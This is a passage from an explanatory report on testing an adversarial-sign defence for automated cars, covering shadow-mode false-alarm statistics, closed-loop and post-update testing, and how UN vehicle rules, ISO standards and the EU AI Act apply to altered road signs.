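False alarms are rare, so a test track can't provide enough of them to measure. The wrapper can instead run in ordinary customer cars in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have done but does not control the car.

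Suppose the designers will accept one needless braking per 100,000 signs. To show this at 95% confidence, they need about 300,000 signs without a single needless braking, or about 474,000 if the car brakes needlessly once. A car that passes 100 signs a day would take more than eight years to reach 300,000, while 1,000 cars would take three days. But if those cars all drive to work along the same roads, they pass the same signs repeatedly. The engineers should count different signs and extend the test through a winter.

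The engineers also have to determine which alarms were false. They can check every alarm by hand if there are only a few. For accepted readings, they can check a random sample and every place where several cars' readings differed.

#### Closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its own readings, and its actions change what the camera records next. In shadow mode, the wrapper's decisions have no effect on the car, so they can't change what the camera records. Without closed-loop tests, the engineers would know how often the car misreads signs, but not how much harm the misreadings cause.

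Suppose stickers delay the detection of a stop sign from 50 metres to 15. A test that only checks whether the car detected the sign would count the attack as a failure. But a car at 25 mph needs about 21 metres to stop at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, so it would pass the stop line by about 6 metres. To stop in time, it would have to brake at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is harder on the driver behind. Conversely, a false speed limit reading of 85 does no harm if the planning software discards it.

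D'Urso and colleagues plan to have their model car brake when it detects a stop sign, and to measure how much later it detects the sign and how far from the right place it stops. A test of a full-size car should also measure how far it exceeds the speed limit, how hard it brakes and the gap to the vehicle behind. Engineers can run the dangerous cases in simulation and a smaller number on a track to check that the simulation is realistic.

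Engineers should run each scenario in four ways, with the sign altered or unaltered and the wrapper on or off. Suppose, using invented figures, that in every million signs the wrapper prevents a car from running nine altered stop signs but causes 100 needless stops. If running a stop sign is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the wrapper prevents 9,000 units of harm and causes 100. If altered signs were 100 times rarer, it would prevent only 90 units while still causing 100. Because nobody knows how common altered signs are, the engineers should calculate the rate of altered signs below which the wrapper does more harm than good, then judge whether the real rate is likely to be higher.

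The fallbacks need closed-loop tests too, including takeovers by ordinary drivers who do not expect an alarm.

#### Retesting after updates

An update to the perception model can change which stickers fool it, even if average accuracy improves. It can also make the wrapper's calibration less accurate. A new camera, a new map supplier or a launch in another country can have similar effects.

Engineers can test a changed threshold on recorded images within hours. A new perception model needs a new adaptive test, because stickers designed for the old model only test whether the attack transfers. The old tests are still worth repeating, because they can reveal that an update has brought back a weakness an earlier update had fixed.

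### Security rules for cars

UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cyber security is in force, and 58 parties to the underlying agreement were applying it in 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect the vehicle against them, and test the protection before applying for approval. The approval authority then checks a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, focusing on high risks. After sale, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks, and the vehicles have to log data that helps investigators analyse any attacks.

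The cautious course is to include altered signs in the risk assessment. Under the regulation, manufacturers must consider "other relevant threats" as well as those it lists, and a sticker that makes the car's software report the wrong speed limit seems relevant. A lawyer could still argue that the sticker falls outside the regulation's definition of cyber security, which is protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components", because the sticker never touches the car.

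A manufacturer that does so has to show that it identified the risk, chose a proportionate protection and tested that protection. The authority must refuse approval if the testing was not "appropriate and sufficient". Whether three runs meet that standard is open to dispute, so a manufacturer should be ready to justify the number it chose.

The rules may soon extend to companies that operate driverless fleets. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom proposed changes in April 2026 because an operator under cyberattack could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The regulation covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers, but operators are the manufacturer's customers. This risk matters for any wrapper that relies on remote assistants or fleet warnings.

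### The new UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

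Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of December 5, 2026. A July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must give its reasons if it decides not to adopt it.

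In the meantime, the EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

The UN rules contain few fixed tests with a pass mark. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to submit a safety case, which uses structured claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also show that the system obeys traffic law and has a safe fallback, and must then monitor the vehicles in use.

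This comparison with a human driver sets a demanding standard for altered signs. A careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drove through would do worse. A careful driver might misread a taped 35 as 85, but would not drive at 85 mph past a row of houses. The safety case could use the closed-loop tests to show that the car also stops at the altered stop sign and keeps to a safe speed past the houses.

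The new rules do not cover ordinary driver assistance, so they would not apply to a system that only displays speed limits while a person drives.

### Two ISO standards with a gap between them

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera that works as designed but misreads a dirty sign is a typical case. A manufacturer that follows the standard must identify conditions that could trigger such errors, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats.

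ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and adds guidance on topics such as training data, testing trained models and monitoring them in use. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must review later. Neither document is a law, but a manufacturer can cite both to support a safety case.

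ISO 21448 distinguishes safety problems from security problems, and a strip of tape on a sign can cause either. If the tape blew there, the misreading is a safety problem, and if somebody put it there to mislead cars, it is a security problem, even though the car makes the same error. If separate safety and security teams each assume that the other is testing altered signs, nobody will test them. One team should therefore be responsible for all the altered-sign tests, with the results available to both.

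### How far the EU AI Act reaches cars

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit of these rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, which is close to what a wrapper does.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's sign recognition. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act's duties, and EU vehicle approval law is on that list. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under vehicle law.

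The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The European Parliament gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for the rules to apply to high-risk AI systems that are safety components of regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that this date is for products in Section A. Cars are not in Section A, so a manufacturer should not expect Article 15 to start applying to its cars in 2028.

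ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of the stand-alone systems that must comply with the Act from December 2, 2027. An AI system that helps manage traffic could therefore have a direct legal duty to withstand adversarial inputs before cars do.
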